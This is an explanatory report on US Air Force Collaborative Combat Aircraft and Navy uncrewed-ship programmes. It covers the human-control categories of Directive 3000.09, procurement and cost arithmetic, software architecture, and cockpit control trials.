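# Human-machine teaming and reduced crews in US Air Force and Navy autonomy programmes

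## What the programmes are and what "human control" means in them

Crewed-uncrewed teaming means people in one vehicle working with uncrewed vehicles on a shared task. The US Air Force and Navy both fund it. The Air Force is buying uncrewed jets that a pilot in a crewed fighter directs. The Navy funds research into the methods such machines need and has begun to buy ships designed to sail without a crew. The Pentagon says publicly that people stay in charge of decisions to attack. The strength of that commitment depends on a few definitions, most of them in one policy document, Directive 3000.09.

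### Aircraft, research and ships

The Air Force programme is called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), as are its jets. It grew out of an idea called Loyal Wingman, in which an uncrewed aircraft might replace the wingman, the second pilot who supports and protects a fighter pilot. In June 2026 the service awarded production contracts for two models, the General Atomics FQ-42 and the Anduril FQ-44; the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives an eventual goal of about 1,000 aircraft. The Air Force separately bought the mission autonomy software, which turns a broad order, such as patrolling an area, into manoeuvres and actions. Every supplier has to build to a common design that the government owns, so that one company's software can run on another company's jet. What a CCA can do on its own therefore depends heavily on its current software,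 and can change while the airframe stays the same.

The Navy's Science of Autonomy programme is part of the Office of Naval Research, which pays for basic and early applied research, and it produces no vehicles. The office's *Science of Autonomy* page asks for methods with a rigorous mathematical or scientific basis, and rules out work on new platforms, sensors or communications hardware. It lists conditions found at sea: long deployments, few staff, and radio links that are weak, noisy and intermittent. One strand of the research is on new ways to divide roles between humans and machines, including human-machine teams.

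On 29 September 2026 the Navy announced an order for 30 medium unmanned surface vessels (MUSVs) at around $40 million each, as Ceder (2026) reported in *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*. These vessels are connected to the Navy's research, but only loosely. At a panel in April, described by Duffie (2026) in *'We Think in Decades'*, the Chief of Naval Research, Rachel Riley, counted two earlier crewless ships, Sea Hunter and Sea Hawk, among the office's successful investments. Riley said the method was to start with basic research and then bring in industry. The new vessels come from industry, and HII, one of the three builders, will run its own autonomy software, Odyssey, on the ten it delivers, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms*. Results from Science of Autonomy reach the fleet indirectly, if at all, through companies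 and later projects.

### Why the services want them

Cost is the most common reason given for the programmes. The Air Force wants "affordable mass", which Castillo (2025), in *DAF begins ground testing for Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, explained as combat power at a fraction of the cost of traditional fighters. That comparison makes the CCA look slightly better than it is, since the jet needs a crewed fighter to direct it. The Navy's version of the argument is that spreading its capabilities across more ships reduces risk, because it would not have "too many eggs" in a few expensive ones, as the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* put it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the same case for the whole military when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, saying "Today we need both quality and quantity" (The Straits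 Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

Commanders can also send an uncrewed ship where they would hesitate to send a crew. The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B* quotes the Chief of Naval Operations describing the MUSVs as vessels that can be "placed at risk without placing Sailors at unnecessary risk". The Air Force makes a similar case for CCAs, saying they will help crewed fighters survive in defended airspace. Both statements concern the services' own people. Removing the crew does not by itself reduce the danger to bystanders or to friendly forces in the wrong place.

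Speed was an argument for autonomy before the current purchases. A 2019 briefing from the Office of Naval Research, Stack's *Autonomy & Autonomous Unmanned Systems*, lists "adaptation at machine speed" among the reasons to pursue intelligent uncrewed systems. In April 2026 the Pentagon went further in a revision of its targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg reviewed and NDTV reported in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. It also says that the pace of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The revision envisages less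 human control than the official described, but the two statements are compatible if the official's describes the present and the revision's describes a possible future.

It takes time for a person to approve each attack, so anyone who wants the fastest possible reaction has a reason to do without that approval. The other aims give no such reason, because an uncrewed jet costs the same and spares the same pilot whether or not a person approves its attacks.

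The remaining aim is to need fewer people. In an archived plan, *Autonomy and Unmanned Systems*, the Office of Naval Research hoped for affordable ways to do things that would otherwise cost too much or "result in impractical manning". The Air Force expects the unit that will keep CCAs ready at Beale Air Force Base in California to need far fewer airmen than other units.

### Nobody on board is not the same as fewer people

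Removing the people on board an aircraft does not necessarily reduce the total number of people needed to operate it. *New CCA Unit at Beale Won't Be 'Schoolhouse' to Teach Pilots*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes an Air Force spokesperson as saying that the unit's personnel needs would be "an order of magnitude lower" (about a tenth) than those of fighter units or of units with remotely piloted aircraft. Remotely piloted aircraft already have nobody on board, but crews on the ground fly them, and mechanics and other staff support them. The expected saving over those units must therefore come from something other than an empty cockpit.

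The saving at Beale has another source. Castillo explained that because CCAs are semi-autonomous, the unit can keep them ready while flying them very little. The software doesn't need frequent flights to stay proficient, as a human pilot does. Fewer flights mean less maintenance and fewer maintainers. This was a May 2025 forecast about a unit that did not yet exist. It excludes the fighter pilots who will direct the jets and the people who will train them, since the unit is not a school. The forecast is also for peacetime, and in a war the aircraft would presumably fly a great deal and need more mechanics.

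It is also hard to count the people needed to operate crewless ships. In the Navy's tests, each vessel had to run for roughly 26 hours and more than 360 nautical miles on a single input from a command station, according to The Vanguard USA. That measures how seldom the ship needed an order, but not how many people stood ready to give one or how many it takes to load, repair and refuel a ship with no crew to do those jobs at sea.

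### In, on and out of the loop

Most public argument uses the phrase "human control", but US policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard is set out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has since ordered an update. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses that the standard means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it, and that the appropriate level varies from case to case.

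Engineers and analysts more often talk about a loop, meaning the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. A person can be in that loop, on it or out of it. The directive uses different terms, which the Congressional Research Service matches to these as follows.

| Loop term | What the person does | Category in Directive 3000.09 | Key words of the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
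| Human in the loop | Selects or approves the targets | Semi-autonomous | "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected |
| Human on the loop | Watches, and can stop an attack | Operator-supervised autonomous | "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" |
| Human out of the loop | Activates the weapon, then has no means of stepping in | Autonomous | "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" |

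The table lists three categories, but the directive treats operator-supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous ones. A weapon that a person monitors and can stop is still autonomous because it selects its own targets. The main boundary in US policy therefore runs between "in the loop" and "on the loop", and it depends on whether a person or the weapon selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is.

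The two definitions also overlap, because one is based on capability and the other on purpose. An autonomous weapon is one that "can" select targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended" to attack only what an operator has selected. A weapon that can select its own targets, but whose owners intend never to let it, fits both.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* discusses one such weapon, the Altius, a drone from Anduril, which also makes the FQ-44. The Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on each attack, which puts the person in the loop. The drone could move from one category to another without any change to its airframe.

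### Three weapons, sorted

Suppose a pilot selects an enemy aircraft and fires a homing missile at it. The missile steers itself after launch, and the pilot may be unable to call it back. It is still semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, because a person chose the target. The directive explicitly includes "fire and forget" missiles in this category, provided the crew uses tactics that maximise the chance that the only targets in the seeker's field of view when it switches on are the ones they selected. The same missile would no longer count as semi-autonomous if the crew fired it towards a crowded patch of sky in the hope that it would find something hostile.

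This case also shows that a human in the loop makes a decision before the attack but is not guaranteed the power to stop it afterwards. A supervisor on the loop may have more control in the last seconds than the pilot who fired the missile.

A ship's gun that detects incoming missiles and fires on them by itself is an autonomous weapon, because nobody selects the individual missiles. If a sailor watches the display and can halt the gun, it is also operator-supervised, and the human is "on the loop". The Pentagon's directive exempts such weapons from its extra high-level review when they defend crewed ships or bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and fire only at objects, not people. A neighbouring clause does the same for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels. A crewless ship could therefore carry such a gun, supervised by someone on another ship or ashore, who would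 need a radio link to stop it. If the link fails and the gun keeps firing, the human is out of the loop until the link is restored, even if the weapon is still classed as operator-supervised.

The last case is a drone with orders to destroy any radar it finds in a given area. A person has chosen the kind of target, the place and presumably the time, but the drone is still autonomous because no one has selected a specific target group. Under the directive, such a group has to be discrete, such as "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels", and a general class or type of target does not count. If someone can watch the drone and call it off, the human is on the loop, and otherwise out of it. Just Security cites a similar weapon, the Israeli Harpy, which has been able to detect and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s and was arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition.

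If the operator had sent the drone against one radar station already located on a map, it would have been semi-autonomous. Cases between these two are less clear. Just Security gives the example of a swarm of drones sent against a particular formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt them down one at a time. The operator selected the formation, but the drones would now be judging which tanks had belonged to it, and the 2023 text has no rule for how far a group can scatter before it stops being a group.

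### Moving by itself and attacking by itself

None of these definitions concerns how a machine moves, and the directive excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous. An MUSV that crosses hundreds of miles of sea on one order, following the international rules for avoiding collisions, is highly autonomous in its movement but falls outside the policy as long as it carries no weapon.

There are good reasons to separate navigation from attack. To navigate, a vehicle must work out where it is, what is in its way and which rules of the road apply, and a mistake usually results in a collision or a lost vehicle. An attack requires a judgement about what an object is, whose it is, and whether striking it is lawful and wanted. A mistake in that judgement results in an unintended engagement, meaning force against people or things the operators never meant to attack. Success at one task is weak evidence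 of competence at the other, since a ship could steer safely past a thousand fishing boats without being able to tell a fishing boat from a disguised minelayer.

Designers can also separate autonomy of movement from autonomy of attack. An uncrewed wingman can take off, hold formation, choose its route and search a block of airspace without help, while its weapons stay locked until the pilot names a target. The ship's gun is bolted to the deck but picks its own targets.

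The Air Force uses "semi-autonomous" in two senses. In its announcements about CCAs, the word describes how the aircraft fly, as in Castillo's explanation of why the jets need so few training flights. In the directive, it means that an operator selects the targets. Its use in a press release therefore does not imply that a pilot will approve each attack.

Software can still take part in an attack when the weapon is locked. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot. Only the selection has to be made by a person. A pilot directing a CCA under these rules could therefore be choosing from a list that software had compiled from sensor data no human had looked at.

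## The Air Force's uncrewed wingmen, from research project to production

### What the research projects tested

The Air Force Research Laboratory began its Loyal Wingman work in the mid-2010s to find out whether software could do a wingman's routine flying. In the flight trials, a modified F-16 stood in for an uncrewed jet. It flew in formation with a lead aircraft, left to attack a ground target and then rejoined. Because the F-16 is an expensive fighter, the trials did not show whether a purpose-built uncrewed jet would be cheap.

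The laboratory wanted the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a small jet built by Kratos that first flew in March 2019, to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing some. A separate project, Skyborg, aimed to produce autonomy software that could move from one type of aircraft to another. In 2021 the laboratory flew the software on a Kratos drone and a General Atomics drone.

Two later projects led more directly to the CCA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). One put AI software into three converted F-16s, partly to teach pilots how such software behaves. The other was meant to show that a company could quickly develop a low-cost aircraft with an open software design. For that project, General Atomics built the XQ-67A, which first flew on 28 February 2024 and became the basis of the company's CCA.

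None of the Air Force's new jets descends from the Valkyrie. Anduril's FQ-44 began as Fury, a design from a small North Carolina firm that Anduril bought in 2023. Trevithick (2026) reported in *USAF Orders Both General Atomics' FQ-42 And Anduril's FQ-44 Into Production* that the Valkyrie is going to the Marine Corps, which expects its first ones in 2029. The Air Force kept the idea of an aircraft it could accept losing, and Skyborg's idea that software need not be tied to a particular airframe.

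In January 2024 the Air Force gave five companies initial CCA contracts, and in April it chose two of them, General Atomics and Anduril, to build prototypes. The General Atomics jet first flew in August 2025. Anduril's first flew in late October, months late because the company wanted it to fly semi-autonomously from the start. Both types have fired a live air-to-air missile, Anduril's in July 2026 and General Atomics' in November, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). The targets were digital, so the shots are evidence that the jets can release a missile safely but only weak evidence that they can find and identify an enemy. In October an F-22 pilot directed an Anduril prototype from the cockpit, and both types are due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December.

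### The orders and the budget

The Air Force awarded production contracts to both companies on 17 June 2026, four months ahead of schedule. It had first reopened the competition to all five original bidders, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The contracts cover three batches, or "lots", and the two companies together are to deliver at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. The price is classified, but Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, said it meets or beats the goal of roughly $30 million, one-third of the cost of an F-35.

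The later targets are much larger. In September Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the service intended to field at least 500 CCAs by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). *Air Force picks five firms to build autonomy package for drone wingmen* (Albon, 2024) described a goal of a full fleet of about 1,000 in the late 2030s. The 1,000 figure is rough, because it came from a planning assumption of two CCAs for each of 500 advanced fighters, which an earlier Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, used to work out needs such as training ranges and maintenance.

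The 2032 target requires a steep rise in production. If the Air Force had only its minimum of 150 aircraft at the end of 2030, it would need another 350 in two years, or 175 a year. It has asked for $996.5 million to buy CCAs in fiscal 2027. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027* estimates that this would buy around 40 if each cost just under $25 million. The number could be lower because the money also has to cover initial spare parts. The Air Force wants a further $150 million towards the 2028 purchase and $1.37 billion for research and development.

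Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by early December. The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) offers $977 million for CCA purchases, about 2% less than the request, so the programme's funding seems fairly safe. The timing is less certain. DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* reports that Helfrich said in June the Air Force would award the first lot as soon as the 2027 budget passed. The government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December, and Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* expected lawmakers to write another. If the award has to wait for the budget, as Helfrich said, another stopgap would delay the first lot. Even so, Meink said in September that jets were already coming off both companies' production lines.

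### "Software sold separately"

The Air Force is buying the mission autonomy software separately from the aircraft, through its own competition. Six companies hold six-year contracts that make them eligible to supply it. Three of them, Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace, won funding in June to bring their software as close as they can to the standard for first operational use. This six-month phase should end in mid-December 2026. The Air Force will then keep one or two of the three for another six months, and plans to pick a primary supplier by summer 2027.

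The Air Force can still change that choice, since it can order licences from any of the six companies at any time. At the three-year point, it plans a large fly-off to decide whether to stay with the winner. According to the Air Force statement that Trevithick quoted, a supplier collects its full licence fee only if the software gives the crews a combat capability that fits their needs and feedback.

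All this depends on the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, the government's common design for connecting mission software to an aircraft. Earlier in 2026 the Air Force tested it by putting Collins software on the General Atomics jet and Shield AI software on Anduril's, according to Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*. The test is good evidence that the software and the airframe can come from different companies, but it doesn't show that any of the packages can replace any other without new faults.

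Separate purchasing makes it harder to say who is responsible when a jet does something wrong. The flight autonomy, which sits beneath the mission autonomy, is the software that keeps the aircraft stable and flies it from point to point. Anduril's prototype made its first flights on the company's own flight software and later flew with Shield AI's package. If a pilot orders a jet to patrol an area and it turns into the path of another aircraft, the mission software may have chosen a bad route, or the flight software may have failed to follow a good one. Both may also have worked as their makers intended, but the mission software planned a tighter turn than the jet could make with a full load of missiles.

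A company testing its own product could easily miss the last kind of fault, because it appears only when the two products are used together. The Air Force owns the design of the connection and decides which software goes on which jet, so it is the natural party to test each pairing and take responsibility for it, whatever the contracts say about who pays. Some faults will still be easy to trace. General Atomics attributed the April crash of one of its prototypes to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, which is a flight autonomy fault.

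Anduril is the only company with contracts for both the aircraft and the mission software. If its mission software wins in 2027, Anduril will be responsible for both layers of software on its own FQ-44, but on the FQ-42 its mission software will fly a competitor's aircraft. If Shield AI or Collins wins, two companies will split responsibility for the software on every jet in the fleet.

The payment rule could also affect which faults suppliers fix. Pilots will notice software that is slow or ignores what they meant, and their feedback should push suppliers to fix it. They are much less likely to notice a dangerous error that occurs once in 10,000 flights. Fixing what pilots report will not necessarily reduce such errors, so the Air Force will have to look for them in some other way.

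### What a fixed sum buys

If a CCA costs $30 million, one-third of the $90 million price of an F-35, the Air Force could buy either ten F-35s or 30 CCAs with $900 million.

Other published prices make the gap wider. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* adds $704 million for five more F-35As, or about $141 million each, while The Vanguard USA's *Air Force targets MMA Reaper successor prototypes in 2028* puts the CCA's target price at roughly $20 million. At those prices the choice is between six F-35s and 45 CCAs. This comparison probably overstates the CCA's price advantage, since the Senate's figure may cover more than the bare aircraft and the $20 million may leave out sensors and weapons. The estimates below use the Air Force's own three-to-one ratio.

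CCAs also need a fighter to direct them, which a count of aircraft does not show. With two CCAs to each F-35, the $900 million buys six F-35s and 12 CCAs. That is 18 aircraft instead of ten, but with six pilots in the air instead of ten, and the 12 CCAs are less capable than fighters. However, the Air Force already owns hundreds of F-35s, so for now it can spend the whole sum on CCAs and assign them to existing fighters. The case for CCAs is strongest when they add to an existing fleet, and weaker if the Air Force would have to buy the fighters too.

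The result also depends on losses. The table assumes that every surviving aircraft flies on every mission, that nobody replaces the lost ones, and that the enemy shoots down 1% of F-35s per mission. The loss rates are made up for illustration.

| Bought with $900 million | Lost per mission | Left after 10 missions | Left after 30 missions | Total flights in 30 missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 F-35s | 1% | 9 | 7 | 260 |
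| 30 CCAs | 1% | 27 | 22 | 780 |
| 30 CCAs | 3% | 22 | 12 | 600 |
| 30 CCAs | 5% | 18 | 6 | 470 |
| 30 CCAs | 10% | 10 | 1 | 290 |

Even at a 10% loss rate, the CCAs make slightly more flights than the F-35s, but they make most of them early and hardly any are left at the end. They therefore suit a short war, or the first days of a long one, better than a long war without replacements. In a long war, the useful figure is the average cost of losses per flight, the price multiplied by the loss rate. For an F-35 at a 1% loss rate, this is $900,000. For a CCA, it is the same at 3% and $3 million at 10%. On this measure, the CCA is cheaper as long as the enemy shoots it down less than three times as often per flight as the fighter.

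None of these sums includes a value for the pilots. In the example, the Air Force loses two or three F-35s over 30 missions, each with a person on board, but it can lose every CCA without losing anyone. That probably matters more than the money to many in the service.

A shorter service life makes the CCA less economical in peacetime. An F-35 that costs $90 million and serves for 30 years costs $3 million a year to own, before fuel and upkeep. A $30 million CCA that is obsolete after ten years costs the same per year. The CCA would still cost less to run if it flies as little in peacetime as the Air Force expects.

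The CCA is a bargain only if the Air Force buys a lot of them, because each aircraft also carries a share of the development cost. The Air Force had spent almost $1.91 billion on development by the time of the 2027 request, and the $1.37 billion it wants next would bring the total to about $3.3 billion. That would add $3.3 million to the price of each aircraft if it bought 1,000, but about $22 million if it bought only 150, nearly doubling the cost of a CCA. The figure for the first 150 is actually lower, because some of the money is for later models.

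### Range, bases and losses

It is unclear whether a small, cheap jet can fly far enough for a war in the Pacific. Anduril, which makes the FQ-44, says the jet has the ferry range (the distance it can fly one way between bases) to deploy anywhere in the world, and a combat radius well beyond that of current crewed fighters. Combat radius matters more here because it is the distance an aircraft can go to fight and still return. Anduril made these claims on the day it won the contract and gave no figure for either. General Atomics based its jet on the XQ-67A, which favoured endurance over speed and manoeuvrability, so the company seems to have accepted a similar trade-off.

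A jet with a short range has to take off from somewhere within reach of Chinese missiles. The Air Force's response is to spread its aircraft over many small sites instead of a few large bases, and Anduril says the FQ-44 can use short runways. Dispersal makes each site a less valuable target, but fuel, missiles and mechanics have to reach more places. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress ask how the Air Force would store and transport hundreds of large uncrewed aircraft, and whether it has planned properly for building, testing and using that many. The House Armed Services Committee has asked for a briefing on, among other things, whether the companies can go from prototypes to full-scale production.

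The Air Force has two replies to doubts about whether the jets would survive combat. The first is that they will be hard enough to hit. General Atomics says that carrying missiles inside the FQ-42 makes it stealthier, an advantage the FQ-44 lacked when it fired its test missile from under the wing. The second is that the jets are useful even when the enemy shoots at them. General Kenneth Wilsbach, now the Air Force's chief of staff, argued in 2023 that CCAs would create "so many targets out in the battlespace" that an enemy would have to decide which ones were worth a missile. This is plausible when the enemy is short of missiles or cannot tell a CCA from a fighter. An enemy that can tell them apart could save its best missiles for the fighter, and shooting it down would leave the CCAs with no one to direct them.

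Trevithick, a journalist who has followed the programme closely, still called it "high-risk" on the day of the production awards. He thought buying two very different designs would reduce the risk and give commanders more options. Having two designs should reduce the risk from a weakness in one airframe, but it offers little protection against a fault in mission software that both use.

The CCA is closer to what the laboratory meant by "attritable" than to "expendable", because the Air Force wants it back but could tolerate losing some. If 100 CCAs flew one mission a day and 3% did not return, the Air Force would lose three a day, and the roughly 40 jets in the 2027 request would replace less than two weeks of losses. The service's other purchases suggest that it sees this problem. It is developing the Massed Modular Aircraft, a slower strike and surveillance drone, at about $10 million each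 before sensors and weapons. It also expects to have tens of thousands of low-cost cruise missiles, which are expendable in the ordinary sense, by 2030.

The next version may be even more expensive. Nine companies are competing for it, and as many as six designs could go forward after an early concept phase that might end by May 2027 (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead*). The Air Force has not published firm requirements, but in January 2025 the Congressional Research Service thought the second version could be a more complicated aircraft with stealth technology. Such a jet would probably survive more missions, but commanders would be more reluctant to risk it.

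## How a fighter pilot directs an uncrewed aircraft

A fighter pilot gives a CCA a task rather than flying it by remote control, and software on board works out how to carry out the task. Air Force officials have said so throughout the programme, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force conducts tests of CCA ground control system prototypes*. It is hard to see how else it could work, since the pilot already has a fighter to fly.

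### One order from start to finish

Suppose an F-22 pilot wants an uncrewed wingman to guard the sky to the north against enemy aircraft. The pilot orders a combat air patrol, in which an aircraft flies a repeated pattern over one area, ready to intercept anything hostile. This example is invented, but an F-22 pilot gave an uncrewed jet this kind of order in February 2026.

The pilot starts with a map display showing the uncrewed wingman's position, then selects the aircraft, the task and the area. Up to this point, the software has only chosen which tasks to offer. Most possible mistakes at this stage are the pilot's, such as tapping the wrong aircraft or marking the wrong area, and they are easier to make in combat. If the map is a few seconds out of date, the pilot may also give an order that no longer fits the situation.

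A datalink, a radio connection for data, then carries the order to the wingman. The pilot wants to send the order without the enemy noticing the signal. Link 16, a widely used military network, transmits in all directions, and TWZ's *F-35 AI-Enabled Drone Controller Capability Successfully Demonstrated* points out that using it would make both aircraft easier to find. The F-22 and F-35 each have a directional link that is much harder to detect, but the two links cannot communicate directly with each other. A wingman that worked with both fighters would need both kinds of radio, or another aircraft to translate. The enemy may also jam the link. The worst case is probably that the pilot believes an order has arrived when it hasn't, so the wingman has to acknowledge the orders it receives.

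Mission autonomy software now turns the order into a plan. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen called this software "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. Jensen commands the Experimental Operations Unit, which is working out how to use CCAs. For the patrol, the software chooses the route, the height, the shape of the pattern and where to point the sensors. The pilot may see only a line on the map. The software can follow the order exactly and still do something the pilot did not want. For example, the pilot meant that nothing should get past on that side, but the software keeps to the marked area while an enemy flies by ten miles outside it. A human wingman would probably have guessed the purpose of the order, or asked.

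Flight autonomy then carries out the plan. It moves the control surfaces, controls the engine and keeps the jet within its limits, while the pilot sees only a symbol turning on the map. A fault here can destroy the aircraft within seconds, as the autopilot error did to a General Atomics prototype in April. Flying close to other aircraft is also difficult. TWZ's *F-22 Raptors Will Be First To Control 'Fighter Drone' Collaborative Combat Aircraft* reports that in March 2025 Colonel Derek Brannon of the Marine Corps said his service still had a lot to learn about flying such a jet next to an F-35 "and not hitting each other".

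Finally, the wingman reports back. In a May 2026 test with an F-35, a drone sent back its location, altitude and velocity along with responses to the pilot's commands, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. A pilot can tell from position and speed that a wingman has turned, but not why. The pilot also can't tell an old report from a new one unless the display shows how old each report is. If the patrol is in the wrong place, the pilot sends a correction and the process repeats.

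### The common design that joins the software to the jet

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) sets the format for data passed between the mission software and the flight software. Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* describes it as a baseline architecture developed by a consortium. In a simple version, the mission software would send a heading, an altitude and a speed, and the flight software would return the jet's position and fuel, or reject the command if the jet could not carry it out. A company can then write mission software without knowing how the airframe works internally.

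Keeping the mission software separate from the flight software is also a safety measure. The Air Force can update the mission software often without risking the jet's basic airworthiness, because the flight software stays the same. This protects well against commands that would break the aircraft, but much less against a command that is easy to fly and still wrong, such as a gentle turn into airspace the jet should not enter.

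On 12 February 2026, U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026) announced that the service was putting A-GRA on the prototypes of both jets, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. It also said that Collins Aerospace and Shield AI had both started semi-autonomous flight testing. This was slightly premature, as DefenseScoop's *Air Force begins testing mission autonomy package for CCA prototypes* reported that Anduril and Shield AI had not yet flown together in this way but expected to "very soon".

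The General Atomics jet had flown with the Collins software. A person on the ground switched on the jet's "autonomy mode" and sent it commands, which it followed for more than four hours, according to Air Force Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026). These flights tested the connection between the software and the aircraft, not a fighter pilot's workload.

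Anduril's prototype followed on 24 February. It took off and flew itself to a set point, where Shield AI's software took control and completed a series of test tasks. Anduril's own mission software, Lattice, then replaced Shield AI's in mid-air and repeated the tasks before the jet landed. At the time the Air Force was not considering Lattice for the first CCAs, but it is now one of the three packages competing for use on them.

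The February flights covered three of the six possible pairings of software and airframe, one of which was Anduril's software on Anduril's jet. No software package flew on both airframes. Colonel Helfrich said the work proved that the service could put the best algorithms on any jet built to the standard, but the flights did not show that much.

### Why tablets are hard to use in a fighter

In most of these trials, the pilot gave orders on a touchscreen tablet, which companies chose largely because tablets are quick to install. Two Raytheon engineers told TWZ in 2022 that giving pilots a tablet is faster and easier than changing the software that runs a fighter's electronics and weapons, although pilots do not want another thing to look at in the cockpit.

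TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* quotes Michael Atwood of General Atomics, who has flown with a touchscreen. He found it "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone operate its weapons, while also thinking about where another aircraft was and what it would do next. A touchscreen has no switches to feel for, so the pilot has to look down at it. In a hard turn, the pilot's arm also weighs several times what it normally does. An F-22 has one seat, so the pilot has to fly the jet and direct the uncrewed aircraft without help from anyone else on board.

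In Lockheed Martin's 2024 tests, a controller in the back seat of an L-39, a light jet, used a touchscreen to send two other jets against simulated enemy fighters. The controller was not flying the L-39, so the tests are poor evidence of how well a pilot can fly and direct other aircraft at the same time.

The Air Force's 2026 budget request included just over $12.2 million for 142 tablets and their cables, so that F-22 pilots could direct uncrewed aircraft. That is about $86,000 per tablet, and roughly one tablet for every combat-ready F-22. The Air Force planned to fit 56 aircraft that year, according to HigherGov's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Mods*. John Clark, who then ran Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, said in 2024 that a tablet might be the fastest way to start experimenting but "may not be the end state".

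The F-35's wide cockpit touchscreen could improve on it by showing the wingmen alongside everything else. The Raytheon engineers had also looked at voice control. They thought it would be easier to build than a home voice assistant, because pilots already talk to human wingmen in set phrases from a tactics manual. They accepted that it would be difficult to handle an excited pilot who might not stick to those phrases.

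The other approach is to reduce the number of orders the pilot has to give. In 2022 TWZ described Lockheed Martin's idea of wingmen that would work largely on their own in the background and refer only certain tactical questions to the pilot. This would reduce the pilot's workload but leave more decisions to software. The Air Force wants both a cockpit that one person can manage and close control of armed aircraft, and each makes the other harder to achieve. The same trade-off affects how many wingmen a pilot can direct.

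### The flight trials

In October 2025, an F-22 pilot directed an uncrewed jet over Nevada in the first publicly known flight of this kind. Breaking Defense's *In a first, F-22 pilot controls wingman drone from cockpit* (2025) gives the date as 21 October, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls 'CCA Surrogate' Drone from Cockpit* gives 17 October. The uncrewed jet was an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone that the company uses as a stand-in for a CCA. The pilot used a tablet connected to a module that makes it easier to add new software to the F-22. Matching radios in the two aircraft carried the orders.

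The companies paid for this flight themselves and released no pictures or further details of the mission. Lockheed Martin (2025) praised "simple and intuitive interfaces in the cockpit". Without a measurement of the pilot's workload, this praise gives little reason to doubt what Atwood said about tablets.

The Navy is also planning uncrewed wingmen, and on 11 December 2025 it flew two uncrewed jets off California under the direction of a simulated F/A-18 fighter. The jets were BQM-177As, small aircraft that normally serve as targets, and Shield AI's software flew them. According to Southern Maryland News Net, the simulated fighter ordered the jets to defend two or more patrol areas, and they responded as ordered when two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter.

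A Navy official said the trial was the first time the team had flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the visual range of its remote-control operator. The trial also used the Navy's version of the A-GRA interfaces. It is reasonable evidence that the software can manage two real aircraft against a moving enemy. But nobody had to direct the aircraft while flying a real fighter, and the programmers presumably determined how easy the enemies were to identify.

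The F-22 and the MQ-20 flew together again in February 2026, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilot ordered the drone to manoeuvre, change its route, fly combat air patrols and carry out simulated attacks. General Atomics said the drone had used its own sensors to "make independent decisions". The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) noted that the details remained undisclosed, so it is unclear which decisions the drone made.

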